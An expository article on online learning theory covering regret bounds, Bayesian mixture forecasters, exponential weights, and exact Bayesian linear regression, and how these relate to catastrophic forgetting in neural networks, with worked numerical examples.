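# Online learning in neural networks: regret guarantees, forgetting and the Bayesian ideal

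## Regret, Bayesian updating and forgetting

Online learning is machine learning from data that arrive one item, or one batch, at a time. For example, a program that forecasts electricity prices makes a forecast today, receives the true price tomorrow, adjusts itself and forecasts again. Each item is used first to test the program and then to train it, so training and testing are not separate phases. The sequence of data is called the *stream*, and the program is called the *learner*.

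Theorists have designed learners whose total error on any stream of data is provably close to that of the best fixed rule chosen after seeing all the data, even if an opponent picks the stream to cause mistakes. Neural networks usually come without such a proof, and a network that learns one task and then a second can lose the first quickly and almost completely. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that the network has room for both tasks, since it can learn both if their examples are interleaved. Experiments by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989, and by Roger Ratcliff in 1990, disproved a 1986 guess by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that the loss would be mild because the many small changes that serve a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on the old one. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect "catastrophic"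 because it was so much worse than forgetting in people.

Some regret guarantees hold on any data stream, yet neural networks can forget half of what a stream contained. One reason is that the theorems don't cover neural networks. Another is that regret doesn't measure forgetting, so a learner can satisfy the guarantees in full and still forget everything it knew about the first task.

### Regret

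Online learning theory treats prediction as a repeated game. In round t, the learner makes a prediction x_t, sees the true outcome, suffers a loss ℓ_t(x_t) that measures how bad the prediction was, and updates itself. The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) starts with a game of guessing numbers between 0 and 1, where the loss is the squared distance between the guess and the number.

If the numbers came from a known probability distribution, the best guess would be its mean, and one could judge a learner by how much more it loses than someone who always guesses the mean. On an arbitrary stream there is no distribution to refer to. The theory therefore compares the learner with a fixed prediction u, the *comparator*, on the numbers that actually came up:

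$$\text{Regret}_T(u) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u)$$

By default, the comparator is the best fixed predictor in hindsight from the *model class*, the set of predictors under consideration. The learner never needs to know which predictor it is.

A learner has *sublinear* regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. Regret divided by T then shrinks to zero or below, so the learner's average loss per round comes to match or beat the comparator's. In the guessing game, a learner can achieve this by guessing the average of all the numbers so far. Orabona proves that this strategy's regret is at most 4 + 4 ln T on every possible stream. The bound is about 32 after a thousand rounds, or 0.03 per round, and about 59 after a million, or 0.00006 per round.

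The proof compares the strategy with an imaginary learner that includes the current number in its average before guessing. This learner's total loss is no higher than that of the best fixed guess. The real strategy's average leaves out only the current number, and one number barely changes an average over many, so the real strategy's extra loss in round t is at most 4/t. Summing 4/t over all rounds gives the logarithmic bound on regret. The proof doesn't assume that the future resembles the past.

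A learner can have low regret and still have high loss, because regret measures its loss relative to a comparator that may itself predict badly. If the numbers alternate between 0 and 1, the best fixed guess is one half, which has a squared loss of one quarter in every round. A learner that also guesses one half has zero regret, even though every guess is off by one half.

### A comparator that changes

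One remedy is to allow a comparator that changes over time. *Dynamic regret* replaces the single u with a sequence:

$$\text{D-Regret}(u_1,\dots,u_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u_t)$$

Regret against one fixed comparator is then called *static regret*. It is the special case in which all the u_t are equal, so a guarantee on dynamic regret is stronger. *Distributed Dynamic Associative Memory via Online Convex Optimization* (2025) points out that static regret can even be negative on a changing stream, because a learner that adapts can beat the best fixed solution chosen in hindsight.

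No learner can guarantee sublinear dynamic regret in the worst case, as *Online Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2016) notes. If the stream consists of fair coin flips and the comparator may change in every round, some sequence of predictions gets every flip right in hindsight, but no learner can expect to get more than half right. Useful bounds therefore have to depend on how much the comparator moves, usually measured by the *path length*, the sum of the distances between each u_t and the next. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses on a bounded set, Orabona shows that ordinary gradient descent with a standard step size has sublinear dynamic regret whenever the path length grows more slowly than √T. A more elaborate method, which runs several copies with different step sizes and learns how to weight them, extends this to any path length that grows more slowly than T.

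### Two ways to update

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into a prediction, by way of a large number of adjustable values called *parameters*. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to adjust them. After each item or batch, it computes the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the latest loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way:

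$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters and η is the step size. The regret proofs for gradient descent require losses that are convex in θ, which a network's losses are not. The formula also has no term for earlier data, so what the network learned from that data is stored only in the current value of θ. A step that lowers the loss on a new task may well move θ away from the values that suited the old one.

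Bayesian updating starts from a different place. It keeps a whole set of candidate models, each with a weight that expresses how plausible it is. The weights before some data are the *prior* and the weights afterwards are the *posterior*. For batches D_1, D_2 and so on, Bayes' rule reads:

$$p(\theta \mid D_1,\dots,D_t) \;\propto\; p(D_t \mid \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D_1,\dots,D_{t-1})$$

Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight in yesterday's posterior by the probability that the model gave to today's data, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The result becomes the prior for tomorrow's data. The learner can discard the old data if, once θ is known, they would add nothing to a model's prediction of the new data, a condition that *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (Kessler, Cobb and colleagues, 2023) spells out. Streams need no special machinery; as *Variational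 Continual Learning* (2017) puts it, "online updating emerges naturally from Bayes' rule." *Exact Bayesian updating* means keeping the entire posterior and predicting with the weighted average of all the models.

A small example shows how the two updates differ. Suppose a learner estimates an unknown mean from noisy measurements, with noise of variance 1 and a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1. The measurements are 2 and then 5. The posterior mean goes from 0 to 1 and then to 7/3. If 5 comes before 2, it goes from 0 to 2.5 and then, again, to 7/3. Kessler and colleagues derive the general formula, in which the order of the data drops out. Now take SGD on half the squared error, starting from 0 with a step size of one half. The order 2, 5 leads to an estimate of 3, and the order 5, 2 leads to 2.25. The latest measurement counts for more. (With step sizes of one half and then one third,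 SGD would have reproduced the Bayesian answer exactly, so in this tiny problem the whole difference lies in the step size.)

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of difference to define forgetting as a loss of predictive information. The paper tests for forgetting by letting a learner update on data drawn from its own predictions. Because such data contain nothing new, the update has destroyed information if the learner's predictions, averaged over all the data it might have drawn, differ from those it made before. In the example, the Bayesian learner initially predicts the next measurement with variance 2, of which 1 comes from noise and 1 from uncertainty about the mean. After an update on a simulated measurement, the uncertainty about the mean falls to one half, but the estimate now varies with the draw, also with variance one half, so the total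 is still 2. The SGD learner has only a point estimate and predicts with variance 1. A simulated update moves its estimate at random with variance one quarter, and the averaged prediction then has variance 1.25 because the update fitted noise.

Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian updating always passes this test, even under *misspecification*, where no model in the class describes how the data arise. Gradient descent fails it, and their experiments found forgetting in every deep learning setting they tried, including ones where the data source never changed. The theorem is limited because the test compares a learner's predictions with its own earlier ones, not with the truth, so a learner that ignores all data also passes. Most researchers measure forgetting by scores on old tasks, and passing the test doesn't ensure good scores. Even exact updating can do badly on old tasks when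 the data source changes partway through, which Kessler and colleagues call forgetting.

### Total loss, retention and plasticity

One might want a learner on a stream to keep its total loss low as the data come in, retain earlier material, and remain able to learn new material (*plasticity*). These are separate goals, and regret concerns total loss.

Suppose Task A lasts 100 rounds and is followed by 100 rounds of Task B, which has the same inputs in the same proportions but with every yes-or-no label reversed. Any fixed predictor that is right about an input in one task is wrong about it in the other, so every fixed predictor makes 100 mistakes in total. A learner that makes 5 mistakes at the start of each task and none afterwards makes only 10. Its static regret is 10 − 100 = −90, which is excellent, but after round 200 it gets every example of Task A wrong.

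Comparing the original learner with two others shows what the score leaves out. One learns Task A and then stops updating. The other adapts as fast as the original but saves the rule for Task A before replacing it.

| Learner | Mistakes on A | Mistakes on B | Static regret | Regret against a comparator that switches once | Rule for Task A after round 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites | 5 | 5 | −90 | 10 | lost |
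| Freezes after A | 5 | 100 | 5 | 105 | kept |
| Files the old rule | 5 | 5 | −90 | 10 | kept |

Neither kind of regret distinguishes the learner that overwrites from the one that files. The frozen learner's static regret can also be surprisingly low. If both tasks lasted a million rounds, its regret would still be 5, although it learned nothing in the second half. A guarantee that covers every stream does rule out the frozen learner, because its regret would be large if Task B lasted much longer than Task A. A worst-case bound therefore requires only enough adaptation to keep up with one fixed predictor, and it doesn't constrain what the learner still knows at the end.

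One might object that the example is rigged, since no single predictor could satisfy both tasks and forgetting A was the sensible thing to do. But the gap remains when the tasks agree perfectly. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied a linear model that fits a series of tasks one after another, where some single set of parameters solves all of them. Write X_t for the inputs of the task at step t, y_t for its targets and w_t for the parameters after fitting it. The average regret and the forgetting after k tasks are then:

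$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\lVert X_t w_{t-1}-y_t\rVert^2 \qquad\quad \text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\lVert X_t w_{k}-y_t\rVert^2$$

The formulas for regret and forgetting differ in one subscript. Regret is measured with the parameters as they stood just before each task arrived, and forgetting with the final parameters on all earlier tasks. Evron and colleagues show that either can be large while the other is small. If the tasks are orthogonal, meaning roughly that they involve unrelated features of the input, then learning one doesn't affect performance on the others and forgetting is zero. But earlier tasks don't prepare the learner for new ones, so regret is large. The opposite happens in a long series where each task closely resembles the one before, most are close to the first, and the last is nearly orthogonal to those. The learner has nearly solved each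 task before it arrives, so regret vanishes as the series grows, while forgetting approaches 1, the maximum on their scale.

That series is an adversarial construction, and much of the forgetting comes from its order. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the same kind of tasks come in random order, expected forgetting shrinks at least as fast as one over the fourth root of the number of steps, however many parameters the model has. Regret and forgetting then both go to zero, but we can't infer one from the other without knowing something about the stream.

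A network can lose plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, whether or not it forgets old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on long series of tasks, some built from the image collection ImageNet, and found that standard methods gradually got worse at learning until they did no better than a shallow network.

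The value of retention depends on whether old material comes back. Suppose Tasks A and B kept alternating for ten blocks of 100 rounds. The learner that overwrites would make 5 mistakes in every block, 50 in total. If the learner that files needs one mistake to notice each return, it would make 5 in each of the first two blocks and 1 in each of the other eight, 18 in total. If Task A never returns, remembering it does not lower the total loss. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this reason that forgetting information that never recurs is not "catastrophic". They would judge a learner with limited computing power by its average performance over an unlimited future. They add that such a learner's regret per round typically never falls to zero, because it cannot hold everything it would need to know.

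Retention can also do harm. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner that trains on all tasks seen so far with one that starts afresh on each task, using the same computation per update. Training on past tasks can give the learner a head start on a new one, but when tasks conflict, it also pulls the learner towards a compromise between them. Starting afresh then gives lower average error if tasks last longer than a critical duration. On Tasks A and B above, the learner that trains on all tasks would receive contradictory labels.

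Retention and adaptation are not necessarily in conflict. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) tested existing methods on large datasets and found that those with the best online accuracy often forgot a good deal. But it attributed their scores partly to the fact that labels close together in the stream tend to be correlated, which a method can exploit without learning much about the inputs. When the benchmark scored predictions on examples from slightly later in the stream, to expose this shortcut, the methods that retained more tended to do better.

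## A finite set of predictors weighted by Bayes' rule

A learner can do exact Bayesian updating when its model class is a short list of predictors. Each of the N predictors assigns a probability to every possible next item, and the learner gives each predictor a prior weight, with the weights summing to one. In every round, the learner predicts with the weighted average of the N probabilities, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) call such a learner a mixture forecaster in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*.

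The natural measure of error here is *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened. If an event occurs, a forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, a forecast of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, and a forecast of zero has an infinite loss. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Probabilities multiply over rounds and logarithms turn products into sums, so a predictor's total log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole stream.

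### The bound and its proof

Let p_i(y_t) be the probability that predictor i gives to the outcome of round t, which may depend on everything seen before, and let q(y_t) be the mixture's probability. Bayes' rule updates the weight of predictor i as follows:

$$w_{i,t} = w_{i,t-1}\,\frac{p_i(y_t)}{q(y_t)}$$

Applying this T times gives the final weight: the prior weight, times the probability that predictor i gave to the whole stream, divided by the probability that the mixture gave to it. Taking logarithms, and writing L for total log loss, we get

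$$L_{\text{mix}} - L_i \;=\; \ln\frac{w_{i,T}}{w_{i,0}} \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w_{i,0}}$$

The left side is the regret against predictor i. The inequality holds because no weight can exceed one. With equal priors, the bound is ln N for every predictor on the list, including the best one in hindsight.

The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from. It holds even if an opponent picks each outcome after seeing the learner's forecast, and the bound doesn't grow with the length of the stream. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives a shorter proof of the same bound. The mixture's probability for the stream is a sum with one term for each predictor, so it is at least as large as any single term.

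Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out that no learner can improve on ln N for every list of N predictors. Suppose there are eight predictors, each certain of a different sequence of three bits. Any learner's probabilities for the eight sequences add up to one, so at least one sequence gets 1/8 or less. If that sequence comes up, the predictor that was certain of it has a loss of zero and the learner has a loss of at least ln 8.

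### Three coins

Suppose the list contains three models of a coin, with heads probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and equal priors. The mixture's first forecast for heads is 0.5. If the first toss is heads, the weights become 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, and the next forecast is 0.62. After ten tosses with eight heads, the results are:

| Model's probability of heads | Total loss (nats) | Final weight | Mixture's regret against it |
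|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.32 | 0.0002 | −7.36 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 | 0.127 | −0.96 |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 0.873 | 0.96 |

The mixture's loss is 5.97 nats. Its regret against the best model is 0.96, which is below the bound of ln 3 = 1.10 because the best model's weight has reached only 0.873. If that weight rose to one, the regret would rise to the bound and stay there.

To see this in terms of betting, suppose a gambler starts with 1 dollar and assigns a third to each model. On every toss, the gambler bets each model's whole current share at even odds, split between heads and tails in proportion to that model's probabilities. By the end, the 0.8 model's share has grown to 2.29 dollars, the 0.5 model's is still 0.33, and the 0.2 model's is almost nothing, for a total of 2.62. Assigning the whole dollar to the 0.8 model would have produced 6.87. The logarithm of the ratio between the two totals is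 again 0.96. Whatever the tosses, dividing the money three ways leaves the gambler with at least a third of what the best model alone would have produced.

The order of the tosses doesn't affect the final weights, because each model's probability for the stream is a product, which is the same in any order. The mixture's total loss is also the same, 5.97 nats, but the order changes how much of it comes from heads and how much from tails. If the eight heads come first, the mixture loses 2.86 nats on the heads and 3.11 on the tails. If the two tails come first, it loses 4.80 on the heads and 1.17 on the tails. By contrast, the SGD learner in the earlier example of noisy measurements ended with a different estimate when the order changed.

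Between tosses, the learner only needs to store the three weights, which contain all the information in the data relevant to choosing among these three models. The weights don't record the order of the tosses. Adding a predictor later that looks for repeating patterns would require the old tosses again, because the probability it gives to a sequence depends on the order.

The *normalised maximum likelihood* forecaster does slightly better than the mixture in the worst case. It assigns each possible stream the probability given by the model that fits that stream best, then rescales these numbers to add up to one. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that it has the lowest possible worst-case regret. For these three coins and ten tosses, that regret is 0.88 nats, against 1.09 for the mixture. But the length of the stream must be fixed in advance, and computing the predictions generally requires summing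 over exponentially many possible streams.

### When no predictor is right

Suppose the coin lands heads 65 percent of the time. None of the three models is correct, but the bound still holds. The 0.5 model has an expected loss of 0.693 nats per toss and the 0.8 model 0.708, so in the long run nearly all the weight goes to the 0.5 model. A forecaster who knew the true probability would have an expected loss of 0.647 nats per toss. After a thousand tosses, the mixture can be at most 1.10 nats behind the best model on its list, but its expected gap to the informed forecaster is about 46 nats.

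An equal average of the 0.5 and 0.8 models would have predicted 0.65 exactly. Bayes' rule weighs the models as rival explanations of the whole stream, so the mixture doesn't settle on that average. To match the best fixed average, a learner has to treat every possible set of weights as a predictor. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that this achieves regret of order N ln(T/N) for log loss and similar losses, as long as the losses stay bounded. The comparator is stronger, but the regret now grows slowly with T.

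Misspecification therefore affects how good the comparator is much more than how closely the learner can follow it. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, find a similar pattern for more general classes. Their learner competes with the best member of one class while the data come from a source in a larger class. Under certain regularity conditions, the expected regret for the worst such source is approximately what it would be if the source had to belong to the smaller class. The regret then depends mainly on the size of the smaller class, and much less on the size of the larger one.

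### Other losses

Log loss suits forecasts that are probabilities. For other losses, the standard method is *exponential weights*, which gives predictor i a weight proportional to exp(−ηL_i), where L_i is its total loss so far and η sets how strongly the weights respond to losses. The learner again predicts with the weighted average. With log loss and η = 1, this method is Bayes' rule with equal priors, because exp(−L_i) is then the probability that predictor i gave to the stream so far.

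For any loss that is convex in the prediction and lies between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that

$$\text{Regret}_T \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}, \qquad\text{which is}\quad \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}\quad\text{if}\quad \eta=\sqrt{\tfrac{8\ln N}{T}}$$

With three predictors and a million rounds, this bound is about 741, while the bound for log loss is still 1.10. The regret per round shrinks to zero, but more slowly than under log loss. The best η depends on T. If T isn't known in advance, the learner can lower η as the stream goes on, which roughly doubles the bound.

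The difference comes from the step where the learner averages the predictions. The proof tracks the sum of the unnormalised weights, exp(−ηL_i), which falls as the predictors incur loss. Under log loss with η = 1, exp(−loss) is the probability forecast for the outcome, so the learner's exp(−loss) is exactly the weighted average of the predictors' values. The log of the total weight therefore falls by exactly the learner's loss in each round, and no approximation error builds up.

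Under absolute loss, the distance between the prediction and the outcome, the match is not exact. Suppose two equally weighted predictors say 0 and 1. The learner predicts one half and loses one half whatever the outcome. Its exp(−η·loss) is then exp(−η/2), slightly less than the predictors' average of (1 + exp(−η))/2. Such a gap can add as much as η/8 to the regret in each round, which gives the second term of the bound. A smaller η shrinks the gap but makes the learner slower to shift weight to the better predictors, which gives the first term. Choosing η to balance the two terms gives the square root in the bound.

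A loss is *exp-concave* if, for some η > 0, the value of exp(−η·loss) for an average of predictions is never below the average of its values for the separate predictions. Log loss has this property with η = 1. Squared loss on numbers between 0 and 1 has it with η = 1/2, which gives a regret of at most 2 ln N on a stream of any length. Absolute loss doesn't have it for any η, and no method can avoid worst-case regret that grows as √T over T rounds. Suppose one predictor always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and the stream consists of fair coin flips. Every learner then has an expected loss of 1/2 per round, and the better of the two predictors beats the learner by about 0.4√T on average. For a stream of 100 rounds, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi calculate that some strategy keeps the regret to at most 5 on every stream, but that every strategy has a regret of at least 3.5 on some stream.

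### A million parameters

The mixture bound applies to any finite list, and a computer stores each parameter of a neural network with a finite number of bits. A network with a million parameters at 8 bits each has 2 to the power 8,000,000 possible settings. If we treat each setting as a predictor and give all of them equal priors, the bound is

$$\ln 2^{8{,}000{,}000} = 8{,}000{,}000 \times \ln 2 \approx 5.5 \text{ million nats}$$

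however long the stream is. Over a billion items, that is 0.0055 nats per item. The comparator is the best of all these networks in hindsight, including any that training would never find. It doesn't matter that a network's loss is not convex in its parameters, which is what blocks the regret proofs for gradient descent, because the mixture averages the networks' predictions and leaves their parameters alone.

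The mixture bound is weak on short streams. In a task with ten equally likely answers, a learner that always gives each answer a probability of one tenth loses 2.3 nats per item. The bound improves on that only after about 2.4 million items.

The greater obstacle is computation. The learner would have to keep a weight for every network and run every network on each item, and the number of networks has 2.4 million digits. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe computation as a particularly important problem for very large classes, and they devote a chapter to classes whose structure allows a shortcut. Some infinite classes also allow one. For the class of all possible coin biases, for example, the average over the continuous parameter has a simple formula. Nobody knows a comparable formula for neural networks in general. SGD avoids the problem by keeping a single setting of the parameters, but it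 loses the guarantee.

### How much prior weight lies near the best predictor

Giving every network the same prior weight also makes the guarantee weaker than it has to be, and unequal weights can improve it. Suppose we divide half of the prior weight evenly among 1,000 small networks and the other half evenly among all 2 to the power 8,000,000 networks. The regret against any of the small networks is then at most ln 2,000, or 7.6 nats, while the bound for the others rises by only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

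The bound also improves, with no change to the prior, when many predictors are nearly as good as the best. Let G be the set of predictors whose total loss is within ε of the best one's, and let w(G) be their combined prior weight. The mixture's probability for the stream is at least the part of the sum that comes from G, so

$$\text{Regret} \;\le\; \varepsilon + \ln\frac{1}{w(G)}$$

This bound also holds on every stream. With 99 coins instead of three, whose heads probabilities are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, the bound from counting rises from 1.10 to ln 99 = 4.60. But on the ten tosses with eight heads, the actual regret rises only from 0.96 to 1.19. The 25 models from 0.66 to 0.90 all have losses within half a nat of the best, so the new bound with ε = 0.5 is 0.5 + ln(99/25) = 1.88. With 999 coins, the bound from counting is 6.91 and the actual regret is 1.20. Adding near-copies of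 models already on the list adds almost nothing to the regret.

*Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) also relies on closeness between predictors. It represents a large class of predictors with a smaller set, chosen so that every predictor in the class is close to one in the set, and combines this set with a modified Bayesian algorithm.

Neural networks contain redundancy of this kind. A network with 1,000 inputs, one layer of 1,000 hidden units and a single output has about a million parameters. If a hidden unit's output weight is zero, the 1,000 weights leading into that unit have no effect and can take any value. A function that needs only ten hidden units therefore fixes about 11,000 parameters: the 10,010 attached to those units and the 990 output weights that must be zero. If each parameter has 8 bits, settings that compute this function make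 up at least 2 to the power −88,000 of the prior. The regret against the function is at most about 61,000 nats, roughly a ninetieth of the 5.5 million obtained by counting settings. Even without being designed to, a uniform prior over parameters thus favours functions that need few units.

Something similar may hold for trained networks whose spare parameters are less obvious. Researchers often find that a network's predictions respond strongly to changes in a few directions of parameter space and barely at all in most others. If only k directions out of d matter, and the data come from a member of the class, the leading terms of the expected regret are about (k/2)(ln T + ln d) under a uniform prior. This estimate is weak because it relies on sensitivity measured at one parameter setting and assumes that the insensitive directions stay insensitive across the whole range of each parameter.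 It also depends on the best network for a particular stream, so we can't calculate it before seeing the data.

No other learner can do much better than the mixture across the whole class. Suppose again that the data come from one of the predictors on the list. Another learner's expected loss can be more than c nats below the mixture's only for predictors whose combined prior weight is at most exp(−c). For c = 5, that is less than one percent of the prior.

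None of these sharper bounds makes the mixture easier to compute, since the learner still has to average over every network. One approximation adds random noise to SGD so that, under suitable conditions, it visits parameter settings in proportion to their posterior weight. Averaging the predictions of several networks sampled this way estimates the mixture's forecast. The regret bound doesn't automatically carry over to a small sample, because the proof relies on the average always including the best network at its posterior weight, and a sample may contain no network close to it.

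## Linear regression learned one observation at a time

Linear regression has infinitely many possible parameter settings, but a learner can still update exactly over all of them. The model predicts a number y from d inputs x by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results, so its model class contains every possible list θ of d weights. If the prior is Gaussian and the noise in y is Gaussian with known variance σ², the posterior stays Gaussian after every observation. The learner then only has to store a mean and a *covariance matrix*, a table with the variance of each weight on its diagonal and numbers elsewhere that describe how each pair of weights varies together.

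### The recursion

The update is simplest for the inverse of the covariance matrix, called the *precision matrix* Λ. When an observation (x_t, y_t) arrives, the learner changes Λ and the mean μ as follows:

$$\Lambda_t = \Lambda_{t-1} + \frac{x_t x_t^\top}{\sigma^2} \qquad\quad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \Lambda_t^{-1}x_t\,\frac{y_t - x_t^\top\mu_{t-1}}{\sigma^2}$$

The term x_t x_tᵀ is a d-by-d table of the products of every pair of inputs. Each round also adds x_t y_t/σ² to the product Λμ. Both updates are additions, so the order of the data doesn't affect the final posterior. Engineers know this method as recursive least squares. Gauss described it in 1821, and Plackett rediscovered it in 1950.

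The learner's forecast for a new input x is a Gaussian with mean xᵀμ and variance σ² + xᵀΛ⁻¹x. The second variance term comes from uncertainty about the weights and is larger for inputs unlike those seen so far.

SGD on half the squared error has almost the same form:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \eta\,x_t\,(y_t - x_t^\top\theta_{t-1})$$

Both updates start from the latest prediction error. SGD multiplies it by the input and a single number η, so it always moves the weights along the latest input. The Bayesian update replaces η with the matrix Λ⁻¹/σ², which depends on earlier inputs and can turn the step away from directions in which earlier data already determine the weights well.

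### A bound for adversarial data

The mixture bound for a finite list doesn't carry over directly, because under a continuous prior any single θ has a prior weight of zero. Kakade and Ng (2004), in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*, proved a bound that works for continuous weights. The prior gives each weight a mean of 0 and a variance of ν², and no input vector is longer than 1. Then on every stream, including one that an adversary picks, the exact learner's regret in log loss against any fixed θ* satisfies

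$$\text{Regret}_T(\theta^*) \;\le\; \frac{\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2}{2\nu^2} + \frac{d}{2}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{T\nu^2}{d\,\sigma^2}\right)$$

The first term is large for comparators that are implausible under the prior, and the second grows with the logarithm of T. With ten weights, ν = σ = 1 and a comparator of length 1, the bound is about 24 nats after a thousand rounds and 58 after a million.

The proof uses the same trade-off as the earlier bound for near-copies of the best predictor. Kakade and Ng place a small Gaussian cloud of variance ε² around θ*. Its average loss exceeds that of θ* by at most Tε²/(2σ²), which falls as the cloud shrinks. But the regret against the cloud is at most its *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the prior, a measure in nats of how far one distribution is from another, and this rises as the cloud shrinks. The best ε is roughly proportional to 1/√T. Each weight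 therefore adds about half of ln T to the regret bound, because a longer stream requires the learner to locate the weight more precisely.

Kakade and Ng also prove that no method can improve on this in the worst case. For ν = σ = 1 and any way of forecasting, some stream forces a total loss of at least

$$\min_{\theta}\left(L_\theta + \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2\right) + \frac{d}{2}\ln\left(1+\lfloor T/d\rfloor\right)$$

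where L_θ is the total loss of the fixed weights θ. When T is a multiple of d, this equals the upper bound exactly.

The guarantee depends on the posterior variance as well as the mean. *Ridge regression* uses the same mean but forecasts with a fixed variance of σ². Kakade and Ng construct a stream for a single weight, with ν = σ = 1, on which ridge regression does badly. The first T items have x = 1/√T and y = 1, and one last item has x = 1 and y = 0. Both learners reach a mean of √T/2 and miss the last item by that amount. Ridge regression forecasts with variance 1 and loses T/8 on it, while the exact learner has a variance of 1.5 and loses only T/12. Leaving out the constant that every Gaussian forecast incurs, ridge regression loses about 3T/8 over the whole stream and the exact learner about T/3. The best comparator, with its penalty of half its squared length, also loses T/3. (Their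 proof sketch gives T/4, which omits the penalty, but the conclusion is the same.) Ridge regression therefore falls behind the comparator by an amount proportional to T, while the exact learner stays within 0.55 nats of it.

The same theorem covers exact Bayesian logistic regression, which forecasts yes-or-no outcomes. Its posterior isn't Gaussian and no such recursion exists, so the learner has to integrate over all the weights, which is intractable when there are many. If the learner uses only the single most probable setting of the weights, Kakade and Ng's upper bound on its loss is four times the comparator's loss plus a logarithmic term.

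### Two observations, three learners

Two observations are enough to show how exact updating differs from two approximations. The model has two weights, each with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is 1. Observation A has x = (1, 1) and y = 2, so it measures the sum of the weights. Observation B has x = (1, 0) and y = 0, so it measures only the first weight.

The first learner updates its posterior exactly. The second keeps an approximate posterior in which the weights are independent. After each observation, it updates this approximation exactly, then replaces the result with the closest Gaussian that has a diagonal covariance matrix. The third uses SGD with a step size of one half, starting with all weights at zero.

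| Learner | Weights after A, then B | Weights after B, then A | Prediction at A, before B | Prediction at A, after B | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (0.40, 0.80) | (0.40, 0.80) | 1.33 | 1.20 | 0.13 |
| Independent weights | (0.44, 0.67) | (0.40, 0.80) | 1.33 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| SGD | (0.50, 1.00) | (1.00, 1.00) | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

After A, the exact learner's precision and covariance matrices are

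$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} \qquad\quad \Lambda^{-1} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and both weights have a mean of 0.67. The off-diagonal term is a record of the constraint that A placed on the sum of the weights. Because of it, the variance of the sum has dropped from 2 to 0.67, while that of the difference is still 2. B then pulls the first weight down from 0.67 to 0.40. The negative covariance means that if the first weight is lower than expected, the second is probably higher, so the second weight rises from 0.67 to 0.80. That makes up for half of the fall in the first.

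The learner with independent weights has the same mean after A but no off-diagonal term, so B leaves its second weight unchanged at 0.67. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (2023) gives the general rule for this approximation. The mean stays exact, and each variance becomes one over the corresponding diagonal entry of the precision matrix, which is too small whenever that weight is correlated with others. Here both variances are 0.50 instead of 0.67. The sum and difference of the weights both have variance 1, which is too high for the sum and too low for the difference.

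Better variances wouldn't solve the problem. *Good Initializations of Variational Bayes for Deep Models* (2018) derives the best independent Gaussian for both directions of the KL divergence, which isn't symmetric. The table uses the direction that underestimates the variances. The other direction keeps them at their exact values of 0.67, and learning A and then B gives weights of (0.40, 0.67). The first weight is correct, but the second still hasn't moved, and the prediction at A falls by 0.27, more than it did with the underestimated variances.

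If B comes before A, the learner with independent weights ends at the exact mean, because B creates no correlation between the weights and so the approximation discards no information until after A. Its stored covariance is then wrong, so its next update may be wrong too.

Tuning the step size can't make SGD match the exact learner either. The right step sizes reproduced the Bayesian answer in the earlier example with a single unknown mean, but here no step size would let B change the second weight, since B's second input is zero. With steps of one third, SGD would end at (0.44, 0.67), the same point as the learner with independent weights.

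The differences grow if B keeps recurring after A. The first weight goes to zero for all three learners, but the exact learner's second weight rises towards 1. Its prediction at A therefore falls by 0.33 in total, compared with 0.67 for the learner with independent weights and 1 for SGD.

The learners rank differently by total loss. On A followed by B, the exact learner loses 3.44 nats, the learner with independent weights loses 3.40, and SGD loses 4.34 if it forecasts with variance 1. The learner with independent weights does slightly better than the exact learner because its forecast for B was narrower and B fell close enough to the centre. The exact learner's regret against the weights (0, 2), which fit both observations perfectly, is 1.60 nats. Kakade and Ng's upper bound on this regret, adjusted because A's input is longer than 1, is 3.10 nats.

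### Forgetting as a failure of self-consistency

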